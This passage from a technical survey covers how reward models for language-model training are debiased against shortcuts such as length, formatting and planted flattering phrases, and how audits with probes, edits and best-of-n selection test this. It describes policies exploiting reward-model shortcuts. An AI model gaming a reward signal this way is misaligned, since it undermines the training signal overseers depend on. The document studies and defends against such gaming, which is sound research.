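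The drop is 8 points in that example, the same as without noise. It can be larger if raters agree more strongly when the shorter response is better. Even so, a drop well beyond 8 points on data like these is more likely to come from failed optimisation or the removal of real quality than from the independence requirement itself.

Rewards are real numbers rather than yes-or-no predictions, but *Costs and Benefits of Wasserstein Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves a lower bound on error for real-valued predictions too. A simple version follows from comparing averages. If long responses deserve 0.5 points more than short ones on average, but the reward model gives both groups the same average score, the average absolute errors in the two groups sum to at least 0.5.

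### When longer answers really are better

Length is partly a legitimate reason to prefer a response. Users value detail and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, sometimes explicitly ask for a longer answer. If a user asks for a detailed report, a reward model that ignores length will fail to reward part of what the user wanted.

The toy model shows how much information about quality a score loses when it must be fully independent of length. Let quality q and length ℓ each have variance 1, with correlation ρ between them. The best score that is independent of length is q − ρℓ, and its correlation with quality is √(1 − ρ²). If both are normally distributed, picking the best of 100 responses by quality alone raises quality by 2.51 standard deviations on average.

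| Correlation of quality and length | Quality selected by the length-independent score | Length selected by the pure-quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.51 | 2.01 |

Making the reward independent of length loses about 5% of the gain in quality at a correlation of 0.3, and 40% at 0.8. The last column shows that even a reward model with no length bias would make responses longer, because better responses are longer in this example. Length alone is therefore not a reliable way to evaluate a policy.

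*Patterning in Practice* debiases a reward model by reweighting the training pairs, and it deliberately trades performance on easy pairs for performance on hard ones. It aims to raise the loss on a benchmark's easy pairs, where length and formatting point to the correct answer, and to lower the loss on the hard pairs, where they mislead.

### Independence given quality

A better target is for the score to be independent of length among responses of equal quality. The score may still rise with length overall, as long as quality accounts for the rise. The corresponding condition in fairness research is equalised odds, which requires predictions to be independent of the group among people with the same true label.

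In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) use two adversaries, one for each value of the label, to align the groups' representations within each label. The lower bound on error no longer applies, because a perfect classifier satisfies this condition. They also prove that this alignment can't make the gap between the groups' predictions wider than the gap between their base rates. On balanced data, their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier methods. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method that equalised the groups' error rates, but it lost accuracy.

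DIR already conditions on the preference label, because its adversary always receives the chosen response minus the rejected one. If no adversary could predict from this difference which response is longer, the score gap would have the same distribution whether the chosen response was longer or shorter, so the reward model would be equally accurate in both cases. The 8% bound doesn't apply to this condition. Li and colleagues describe their aim as removing information about the attribute from the preference prediction, which sounds like full independence. Training the same adversary on randomly ordered pairs would aim for full independence, and the 8% bound would then apply.

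But a preference label is not a measure of quality, and that is what makes the better target hard to enforce. The same 58% can arise in two very different ways. Perhaps the better response really is longer in 58% of pairs, and raters always choose the better one. Or perhaps the better response is longer in only half of the pairs, and raters wrongly choose the longer one in 16% of the others. Consider a reward model that scores nothing but quality:

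| | Raters are always right | Raters sometimes fall for length |
|---|---|---|
| How often it picks the longer response | 58% | 50% |
| Agreement with raters | 100% | 92% |
| Agreement when the longer response won | 100% | 86% |
| Agreement when the shorter response won | 100% | 100% |
| Full independence from length | Fails | Holds |
| Independence given the label | Holds | Fails |

In the second column, full independence is the right target, and the unavoidable 8% of "errors" are all corrections of the raters' mistakes. Conditioning on the label would train the reward model to repeat those mistakes. We can't distinguish the two cases from the win percentages alone, and real data probably mix them. The accuracies on the two groups imply that the Qwen version of FiMi-RM chose the longer response in about 57% of pairs, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model. The 57% figure is close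 to the human rate of 58%, but whether it is the right rate depends on how much of the human preference for longer responses is justified.

On tasks with checkable answers, one way to protect the preference signal is to hold correctness constant. For example, an adversary could train only on correct maths solutions, like those Yang and colleagues used to test for length bias. But correct solutions can still differ in clarity and completeness, and most dialogue has no answer to check.

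In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) trained networks on 19,200 synthetic CVs whose suitability scores had an artificial gender bias. Because they knew the true scores, they could check how many of the 100 best candidates appeared in each network's top 100. Averaged over nine ways of encoding the text, gradient reversal raised the share of the best women that the networks found from 40% to 61% and lowered the share of the best men from 93% to 91%.

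With one encoding, the error against the biased scores rose from 0.029 to 0.042 while the average share for men and women rose from 67% to 76%. That network would have seemed to get worse if judged only on its training labels. Full independence was a sensible target here because the bias was artificial by design. Deleting names, pronouns and titles from the CVs made the results fairer still.

### Too large a λ, or too few regularisers

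Zhao and Gordon tested their bound with a network that predicted from census data whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, while an adversary tried to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a difference in base rates of 19.7 percentage points. The parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and women that the network classified as high earners.

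| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap | Minimum sum, given the parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The last column gives the theoretical minimum, which is the gap in base rates minus the parity gap. Up to a weight of 5, the network became much less dependent on gender, while overall error rose by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 added 3.5 points of error and barely changed the parity gap. The theoretical minimum also barely changed, so it doesn't explain the extra errors. The network was moving towards a constant prediction. Labelling everyone a low earner would give an overall error of about 0.246 and a parity gap of zero.

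A hate-speech classifier trained to hide which demographic group a post was about showed a milder version of this problem. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) found that performance improved slightly as the weight λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, then fell at 1.0, where the macro-F1 score (an average over the classes) dropped from 0.739 to 0.733. They attribute the fall to losing useful information, but a difference this small could be noise, and their appendix gives different scores for the same range of weights.

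In reward models, DIR's RewardBench accuracy dropped sharply at λ = 10, and CausalRM's maths accuracy declined once its adversarial weight reached 0.2. Yang and colleagues also retrained CausalRM without one or both of its regularisers, information penalties that measure how far each half's distribution is from standard normal noise. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Version | Maths, familiar data (%) | Maths, new data (%) | Planted phrase, familiar data (%) | Planted phrase, new data (%) |
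|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |
| No penalty on the causal half | 67.3 | 81.1 | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| No penalty on the non-causal half | 64.0 | 81.6 | 63.9 | 59.0 |
| Neither penalty | 60.4 | 74.6 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

Without either penalty, the reward model did worse than guessing on dialogue containing the planted phrase. This is the clearest published case of a reward model losing its preference signal during adversarial training.

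One likely cause is that the adversary's loss has no upper limit. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss on a pair to 100 by producing a large signal in the wrong direction for the adversary's current weights. At CausalRM's adversarial weight of 0.05, that lowers the encoder's total loss by 5, whereas going from guessing to perfect preference predictions lowers it by only 0.69. The penalty on the non-causal half discourages such large signals. Yang and colleagues give the same reason for including it, but they don't report the adversary's loss, which would show whether this happened.

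The penalties can cause collapse, because each one is zero exactly when its half carries no information about the response. Accuracy began to fall when the weight on the causal half's penalty reached 0.01, ten times the default. The reconstruction loss is meant to prevent this collapse, but removing it lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points, so the risk was small at the default weights.

### Better policies from debiased reward models

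A reward model can be less accurate on preference pairs and still train a better policy. With Qwen, FiMi-RM was 0.4 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model. But when Zhao and colleagues used each model to relabel data for direct preference optimization, the policy's win rate, without any correction for length, was 67.3% with FiMi-RM and 61.7% with the ordinary model. GPT-4 was the judge, and it tends to favour long answers, so its bias worked against the FiMi-RM policy, whose answers were about a third shorter. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, also rose, from 4.44 to 4.82 with Qwen and from 3.53 to 3.99 with Gemma.

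CausalRM's policies also did well in dialogue. On prompts from new datasets, they beat policies trained with the ordinary reward model in 51.3% of comparisons and lost 16.1%; the rest were ties. Results were similar when two other language models judged the comparisons. The size of the advantage is less certain. Across six benchmarks, the main results imply that CausalRM's win rate exceeds its loss rate by about 38 points, but the 95% interval that Yang and colleagues calculate for the same difference is 17 to 28 points.

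A reward model can also remain accurate on fixed pairs but make the policy much worse. InfoRM, which uses an information penalty but no adversary, came within 2 points of the ordinary reward model's accuracy on both familiar and new maths pairs. Yet policies trained with it solved only 48.0% of familiar problems and 49.9% of new ones, down from 66.9% and 80.0% before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues traced much of the drop to truncated solutions that left out the required final answer.

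## How can a dropped shortcut be told from a hidden one?

Telling a dropped shortcut from a hidden one takes several tests, because each examines a different part of the system and a reward model can pass one and fail another. Probing the encoder shows what it stores, editing a response shows what the score depends on, and optimising a policy against the score shows what someone can exploit. Nobody appears to have run all three on an adversarially trained reward model, so most of the evidence about the tests comes from ordinary reward models and from calculations.

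### From the training adversary to fresh probes

The training adversary's own accuracy is the weakest test. High accuracy means the shortcut is still readable, but chance accuracy is little evidence that it is gone, as the earlier fresh-probe studies showed. The accuracy is still worth logging, because doing so takes no extra work and a late rise is a useful warning.

A fresh probe is stronger evidence if researchers freeze the reward model, split the data by prompt, and report accuracy only on held-out prompts. Otherwise the probe can score well by memorising which prompts tend to get long answers. Researchers can start with a linear probe, then train wider and deeper ones until the loss on held-out prompts stops falling. The probes should take more as input than the vector the adversary was given. For DIR, that means each response's hidden states as well as the difference between them,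 plus earlier layers and averages over tokens.

Interpreting a probe's accuracy requires a baseline. The same probe trained on an ordinary reward model shows how much information about the shortcut the debiasing removed, and one trained on shuffled labels shows how accurate a probe can be by chance.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a stricter baseline for probes that predict properties of words, such as part of speech. Each word in the vocabulary is given a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. The equivalent for a reward model would give each prompt a random label and test the probe on new responses to the same prompts. A probe that did well could identify prompts, and so could guess response length from the prompt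 alone.

If a probe can predict length on unseen prompts, the length shortcut is still recoverable, even if the probe is large and its selectivity is low. Control tasks help to show whether a representation encodes a property or the probe learned to compute it, but the purpose of an audit is to find out whether the shortcut can be recovered at all.

Description length measures how easily a probe learns the shortcut. In the version that Voita and Titov (2020) call online coding, a probe predicts the labels block by block, training on each block after predicting it, and the description length is its total loss in bits. For example, take 10,000 length labels, half long and half short, and two encoders whose probes both end up 90% accurate, with a loss of 0.47 bits per label. If one probe reaches that accuracy after 100 examples, its total is about 4,700 bits. If the other stays at chance until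 it has seen 5,000, its total is about 7,300. Further training would probably bring the shortcut back sooner with the first encoder.

Usable information, a measure from Xu and colleagues (2020), is the reduction in loss that the best probe of a chosen type gets from seeing the hidden states, so it depends on the type of probe. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the hidden states hold 0 bits of usable information about length for linear probes and 1 bit for two-layer networks. Finding 0 bits with linear probes isn't enough to establish that the shortcut was dropped, even when the reward head is linear, because best-of-8 still favoured short responses in that example.

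### The case against relying on probes

A probe can succeed by reading a different feature that correlates with the shortcut. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that even when a concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, a probe is likely to use other features as well, because they can widen the margin between the classes. Methods that rely on the probe, including adversarial ones, may then remove features that the main task needs and leave some of the concept behind.

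In preference data, the correlated feature is often quality. Suppose the encoder stores only quality, and quality and length are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The best probe for whether a response is longer than the median is then right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A probe that can read only an answer's quality can still guess whether the answer is long or short, with 60% accuracy if quality and length have a correlation of 0.3 and 67% if it is 0.5. An encoder that has completely dropped length could therefore appear to leak more than Elazar and Goldberg's adversarially trained tweet classifiers. To avoid this, researchers can train and test the probe on answers that vary in length but not in quality, such as padded and unpadded copies.

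A reward model may also store information that its head never uses. If the head is linear, there is a direct check. Fein and colleagues subtract the average hidden state of concise correct answers from that of verbose correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to a direction p of length 1. Removing this direction from a hidden state h gives h − (p·h)p. If θ is the head's weight vector, the score changes by exactly

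−(p·h)(θ·p)

When θ·p is zero, the direction p has no effect on the head's output, no matter how well a probe can read it. But the check covers only one direction, and Fein and colleagues note that some reward models can encode the same bias along several.

### Editing only the shortcut

To test directly whether the score depends on the shortcut, the tester changes the shortcut in a response, scores both versions and divides the difference by the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt. In the toy model, adding one standard deviation of length changes the score by w/√(w² + σ²) on this scale. This equals the correlation between length and score if quality and length are independent. Otherwise, the correlation also reflects differences in quality, but the edit still isolates w.

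The two measures can have opposite signs. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, penalised padding when correctness was fixed. Yet its scores had a rank correlation of +0.267 with length across the varied responses in RewardBench 2. Correcting the penalty raised this correlation to 0.305, so anyone who looked only at the correlation would have concluded that the correction made the bias worse.

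Both the signed average and the average absolute change are worth reporting, because opposite effects on different prompts cancel in the signed average. Wang and colleagues require an equal score at every value of the shortcut, so a test should include both shorter and longer versions, at several lengths. FiMi-RM's fitted length curve was steep for short responses and flat for long ones, so testing a single edit size could miss much of the effect.

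When editing responses to test for a shortcut, it is hard to change the relevant attribute without also changing quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark covering 12 biases, from human-labelled pairs of responses. For attributes such as length, confidence and flattery, they used a language model to weaken the attribute in the better response and add it to the worse one. For gender and race, they put a short statement of identity before the better response. They then had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the edited responses, and kept a pair only if the model's choice matched the original human label.

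This filter may hide part of the bias. Of the 500 pairs it started with for each bias, it kept 397 for emotional tone but only 291 for length, 327 for gender and 297 for race, even though the gender and race edits left the original text unchanged. Some of the discarded pairs probably reflect ordinary disagreement between Gemini and the human raters. But if Gemini has the bias the test is meant to measure, the filter will discard the pairs in which that bias is strong enough to reverse the verdict. Comparing each edited response with its original would be a more direct check that quality hasn't changed, and on maths problems a program can check the final answer.

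The rewriting model also leaves traces of its own style. Fein and colleagues found that every reward model they tested was slightly sensitive to how typical a response was of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A rewritten response may therefore score higher or lower because of which model rewrote it. The same model can be asked for a paraphrase that leaves the shortcut unchanged, which gives a baseline for this effect.

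A reward model that gave every response the same score would pass all of these tests, so the audit also needs edits that change only quality. Yang and colleagues made such edits to the final answers of maths solutions, using 100 pairs in each direction from each of seven datasets. The table compares the results with the accuracy of the reward models, and of the policies trained on them, on unfamiliar problems.

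| Reward model | Score falls when a correct answer becomes wrong (%) | Reward model's accuracy on pairs (%) | Policy's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 86.1 | 85.6 | 89.6 |
| GoalRM | 70.1 | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary | 65.0 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 29.1 | 82.5 | 49.9 |

The edit test ranks the four policies correctly, while accuracy on pairs ranks GoalRM last and does not reveal InfoRM's failure. Four models are a small sample, but the match has a plausible explanation. InfoRM's score barely depended on the final answer, and the policy trained on it often left the answer out.

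### Pairs in which shortcut and quality conflict

Zhou and colleagues report how often the edit turns a correct judgment into a wrong one. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, were both 83% accurate on the original pairs, but the edits reversed 11.4% of the Skywork model's correct judgments and 23.3% of the Allen Institute model's.

The difference in directed bias is probably even larger. Among the 3,004 pairs that apply to reward models, 288 of the Skywork model's judgments went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. For the Allen Institute's model, the counts were 588 and 161, and accuracy fell by 14.2 points. Many of the Skywork model's reversals may be noise from the rewriting, or the model may penalise some of the attributes. Effects can also cancel across biases, since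 the edits reversed 3.6% of the Skywork model's correct judgments for fake citations but 20.4% for attractive formatting.

If the worse response in a benchmark always has the shortcut, a reward model can score well either by ignoring the shortcut or by penalizing it. Zhou and colleagues trained reward models on extra rejected responses that contained the biased attributes. A Llama-based model trained this way was 77.2% accurate on the original pairs and 83.7% accurate on the edited ones. A model that ignored the attributes should do about equally well on both. The filter may have made the edited pairs easier, but the reward model may also have learned that confident or polished responses are usually wrong.

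*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) introduces tests with the same one-sided design for language models prompted to act as judges. The tests add invented citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting to incorrect answers. Because the source questions have known answers, we can be more certain which response is better than in most dialogue data. Adding these features to the correct answers instead would reveal overcorrection.

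RM-Bench already tests both directions with its hard and easy comparisons, and its normal ones keep the style equal. A simple model can use this to separate style bias from sensitivity to quality. Suppose the score gap between the good and the bad answer is normal with mean m and variance 1, and that style adds s to the gap in easy comparisons and subtracts s in hard ones. Then

easy accuracy = Φ(m + s) and hard accuracy = Φ(m − s)

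where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Solving for m and s with the accuracies that Li and colleagues report for DIR gives the following:

| Adversarial weight | Hard (%) | Easy (%) | Quality signal m | Style bias s | Normal, predicted (%) | Normal, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 88.9 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 72.1 | 73.6 |
| 10 | 64.4 | 74.9 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 69.8 | 71.3 |

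The model doesn't use normal accuracy but predicts it to within two points, which gives the assumptions some support. The larger weight cut the style bias by about three quarters and the quality signal by about a tenth. So most of the fall in easy accuracy on RM-Bench came from losing the shortcut rather than the ability to judge answers. The same calculation isn't possible for the drop on RewardBench, which doesn't vary style in this way.

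### Selection and training at rising pressure

Best-of-n is the cheaper optimisation test because it doesn't require training a policy. Researchers can sample N responses to each prompt once, score them all, and rank them from lowest (k = 1) to highest (k = N). The probability that the response ranked k would win among n responses drawn from this sample is

C(k − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging length, quality and other attributes with these weights gives a curve for every n up to N, although the estimates get noisy as n approaches N. The curve should include several shortcuts, since pressure can move from one to another.

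Increasing selection pressure can expose shortcuts that don't show up in average scores, because selection depends on the highest scores. This applies to the earlier example of long and short responses with equal average scores but unequal spread, and also to rare shortcuts. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that raises its score by four standard deviations. The phrase explains only 1.6% of the variance in scores, and a test set of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no example. But the phrase appears in 0.8% of the responses selected by best-of-8, about 9% of those selected by best-of-100 and 53% of those selected by best-of-1,000. An edit test would detect the effect immediately, but only if someone had thought to test that phrase.

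Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score among the 64 candidate responses to each prompt. For general instructions, its absolute value averaged 0.10 across their five reward models. If scores and lengths were jointly normal, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 candidates at that correlation would change length by about 0.23 standard deviations on average. Fein and colleagues warn that a method that looks successful on a statistic pooled across prompts may not help when choosing among responses to the same prompt.

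Reinforcement learning is the hardest test because the policy can learn to write responses it almost never produced before. Its results can also contradict those of static tests. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes reward models trained to resist adversarial attacks, which is a different goal from debiasing. The model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out data than the ordinary reward model, but a language-model judge preferred the policies trained on it, and those policies tended to drift less from their starting point.

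In their tests of BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues asked a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to rate quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. These ratings are more informative than a token count, which can rise with quality. But the judge may have the same biases as the reward model, so it should also be put through the edit tests. On tasks with checkable answers, a policy trained on correctness alone shows how much extra length comes from the task itself.

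A flat curve is good evidence that the shortcut was dropped, but not proof. The policy may be too weak to find the shortcut, or training may stop before it does. Different policies should therefore be compared at the same divergence from their starting points.

### What the published systems reported

Some results for the four adversarial reward models are missing at both ends of this range of tests. A dash in the table means that no result is known.

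| Test | DIR | CausalRM | FiMi-RM | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's accuracy in training | – | – | – | – |
| Fresh probe for the shortcut | – | – | – | – |
| Edits to the shortcut | Bold text, lists, a flattering phrase | An opening phrase | – | – |
| Edits to quality alone | – | Final answers in maths | – | – |
| Pairs in which shortcut and quality conflict | RM-Bench | – | Pairs in which people preferred the shorter response | – |
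| Best-of-n at rising n | – | – | n = 8 only | – |
| Policy training | Final length | True accuracy during training | Final length | Gap between harm categories |
| Repeated training runs | – | 3 | – | – |

DIR has the most direct evidence about the shortcut, but none of its edits changed length, which was the shortcut in its main experiments. CausalRM has the best evidence that the score tracks quality. Its evidence about what happens to a shortcut under optimisation is the weakest, because Yang and colleagues didn't report the length of the policies' responses. Zhao and colleagues tested FiMi-RM under selection, but only at one mild level. Without fresh probes, we can't tell whether any of the four encoders dropped its shortcut.

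### An audit protocol

The following protocol combines the tests. It assumes a reward model about the size of DIR's, trained for 625 steps on 80,000 pairs in batches of 128.

1. Train five seeds each of an ordinary reward model, the debiased one, and a version whose adversary learns shuffled shortcut labels. The shuffled version shows how much of any change comes from the extra noise in training. DIR took 67 minutes to train on eight GPUs and an ordinary reward model took 50, so the 15 runs would take about 15 hours.
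2. Save about 25 checkpoints from the second half of each run, at irregular intervals so that they don't fall in step with a cycle. Decide which checkpoint is final before looking at any results.
3. At every checkpoint, measure the signed and absolute effects of editing the shortcut, and the effect of editing quality alone. If the signed effect keeps changing sign, training is cycling, and a checkpoint near zero doesn't count as debiased.
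4. Train fresh probes of rising size on the final checkpoint and on several others. Use data with quality held fixed and test on unseen prompts.
5. Compare accuracy on pairs where the shortcut favours the better response with accuracy on pairs where it favours the worse one.
6. Freeze the encoder and retrain the head on new, biased comparisons. Record how many comparisons it takes for the edit effect to return, and do the same with the ordinary reward model.
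7. Sample 256 responses to each of several hundred prompts, and plot length, quality and other possible shortcuts for n = 1, 4, 16 and 64.
8. Train policies on at least three seeds of each reward model and track the same attributes throughout. This is the most expensive step. For CausalRM on maths, policy training took 26 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 6.5 hours for the reward model.

Researchers should report every seed as well as the average, because two seeds with opposite biases can average to zero. The next table shows how to read the main combinations of results.

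| Fresh probe, quality fixed | Edit to the shortcut | Shortcut under optimisation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | No effect | Flat | The reward model dropped the shortcut |
| Above chance | No effect | Flat | The encoder stores it but the head doesn't use it; step 6 shows how easily it could return |
| At chance | Changes the score | Flat or rising | The probe is too weak, since the score itself reveals the edit |
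| Above chance | Changes the score | Rising | The score still depends on the shortcut |
| Either | No effect | Rising | The edits missed a form of the shortcut, or better answers really do have more of it |

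## Do methods without an adversary avoid these failures?

Methods without an adversary avoid some of these failures. Developers can edit a reward model after training, change its training data, or add constraints to its objective. Edits and data changes can't cause the cycling seen in adversarial training, because nothing else is trained against the reward model. But both can leave the shortcut in the encoder and damage the preference signal. Constrained training is still a two-player game, but the reward model is trained against a few adjustable numbers instead of a network.

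| Approach | Can training cycle? | The shortcut in the encoder | How the preference signal can suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a trained model | No | Stays | The edit removes quality that correlates with the shortcut |
| Changing the data | No | Probably stays | Rewritten responses get wrong labels |
| Adding constraints | Yes | Probably stays | Training equalises groups that really differ |

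### Editing the reward head

BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, works on reward models with a linear head. They first train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between chosen and rejected hidden states. It has one coordinate for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. Measurements such as word counts teach each coordinate what to track, and controlled rewrites teach it which direction means more of the attribute. The covariance between hidden states and a coordinate gives a direction C, and the edit changes the head's weights θ to

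θ − α·(θ·C)/(C·C)·C

The score's covariance with the coordinate is then (1 − α) times its old value. Setting α to 1 removes the covariance, much as LEACE does for hidden states, and setting it to 2 flips its sign. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the α that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. Because the change in scores is proportional to α, they always choose the largest α within that limit, even if it reverses the covariance.

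For a new dataset, they choose up to four edits by looking at the responses and scores, without looking at which response people preferred. The table shows gains in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five reward models. The Arena pairs are 1,000 human comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response.

| Method | RM-Bench, hard | Arena pairs | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
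| Up to four edits, chosen for each dataset | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| One edit, chosen for each dataset | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| One edit, fixed in advance | 6.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning on responses swapped between prompts | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten responses | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

BiasReducer had higher average gains than both retraining methods, but part of its lead comes from access to the test responses. With one edit fixed in advance, it gained only 1.0 points on JudgeBiasBench, less than either retraining method.

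In all three benchmarks, the shortcut also appears in the worse answer, so a reward model can gain accuracy by penalising it. For one 1.7-billion-parameter model, a single length edit with α = 1 raised accuracy on the Arena pairs by 4.0 points. The edit selected by Liu and colleagues' rule, with α of at least 1.5, raised it by 16.4 points. Even with several edits combined, this model still scored the longer response higher in 60% of the pairs, so some bias apparently remained.

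One reason may be that the coordinates represent their attributes imperfectly. Their average correlation with those attributes was 0.55 on held-out data, so a score can have zero covariance with the length coordinate and still depend on length. Liu and colleagues also estimate C across prompts, which leaves the same loophole as ODIN's penalty. Estimating C from differences between two responses to the same prompt would close the loophole, but for unclear reasons this lowered the single-edit gain on the Arena pairs by about 15 points.

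Editing can also remove real quality. Suppose quality q and length ℓ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and the head already scores only quality. If the coordinate tracks length perfectly, an edit with α = 1 turns the score into a multiple of q − 0.3ℓ. This is the length-independent score from the earlier calculation, and using it loses about 5% of the quality gained by best-of-100.

Liu and colleagues tested an edited 7-billion-parameter reward model under stronger selection than the best-of-8 used for FiMi-RM. As the number of candidates rose from 16 to 256, responses selected from a Qwen policy grew from 246 to 265 words with the original head and from 221 to 228 with the edited one. After reinforcement learning, the policy's responses averaged 331 words with the original head and 285 with the edited one, compared with 274 before training. A language-model judge rated 74% of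 the trained policy's responses unnecessarily verbose with the original head and 58% with the edited one. It also rated fewer responses sycophantic with the edited head, but the difference was only four responses on 100 test prompts.

The encoder stores length exactly as before. If developers later train the head on biased comparisons, it can relearn the shortcut as quickly as an ordinary head. Adversarial training would slow relearning if it had shrunk the unit that stores length. Developers can repeat the edit after each update, but if they also fine-tune the encoder, they must estimate C again.

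### Fixing neurons at inference time

CIRM changes the activity of certain neurons while the reward model scores a response, and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used 500 benchmark examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. CIRM replaces each of these neurons' activity with its median over the same examples. This affects 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX.

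The easy and hard accuracies on RM-Bench can again be used to separate the quality signal m from the style bias s. Shinoda and colleagues also tested a simpler correction, included in the table, that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Quality signal m | Style bias s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
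| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GRM | Length curve | 69.5 | 67.0 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| FsfairX | Length curve | 59.6 | 80.1 | 0.54 | −0.30 |

CIRM preserved the quality signal but barely changed the style bias. The length curve removed nearly all the bias from GRM but overcorrected FsfairX, which then favoured plain answers. Shinoda and colleagues describe CIRM as avoiding the usual trade-off between biased and unbiased test pairs, but that may be because it had so little effect here.

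Results were similar for policies. When Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label data for a Llama policy, CIRM raised the policy's length-corrected win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. The average response length rose from 2,193 to 2,201 characters, so the improvement didn't come from shorter answers. But the neurons that CIRM doesn't change can still encode length, and further fine-tuning could make the reward model rely on them.

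### Swapping responses between prompts

The swapped-response method in the BiasReducer comparison comes from *RRM*, by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024). They keep each prompt and add the responses written for two other prompts, which gives 14 extra pairs for every original pair. In these extra pairs, an on-topic response always beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses tie. Across the dataset, features such as length and bold text are equally common in on-topic and off-topic responses, so they don't predict the winner in the extra pairs, and developers don't have to know what the shortcut is.

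*RRM* argues that training on these pairs removes the influence of such features, but a shortcut can survive if it works only among on-topic responses. For example, Wang and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the chosen response in 80% of pairs. A reward model could give all off-topic responses the same low score and add 1.39 points to on-topic responses that open with the phrase. This model would fit the extra pairs almost perfectly and would fit the original pairs better than a model that ignored the phrase. A policy could exploit the shortcut fully, because policies normally write on-topic responses.

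The overall results were better than this example suggests. With labels from the new reward model, a policy's average response length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Filtering may explain part of the success. Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the extra pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. A model biased towards length tends to make such errors when the off-topic response is longer, so the filter favours those pairs. In the final training set, chosen responses were shorter on average than rejected ones. Removing the ties, by contrast, changed the policy's average response length by only one character.

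Swapping responses between prompts doesn't help with shortcuts that depend on the prompt, such as agreement with the user's stated opinion, because a response written for another prompt rarely addresses that opinion.

### Rewriting responses

A rewrite keeps the response on topic and tries to change only one attribute. Ng and colleagues describe one such framework, Crome, which teaches a reward model to distinguish real improvements from changes of style. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) applied the idea to length:

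1. They took 50,000 pairs whose preference labels favoured the longer response, and had GPT-4o-mini write versions with the same content at other lengths, and versions with different content at the same length.
2. They scored the pairs with a reference reward model, and flagged a pair as length-biased if its preference reversed in more than half of the comparisons with same-content versions. This applied to 47% of pairs.
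3. For a flagged pair with longer response A and shorter response B, they trained the reward model to prefer B to a version of A cut to B's length. They also trained it to prefer A to an equally long version with worse content.

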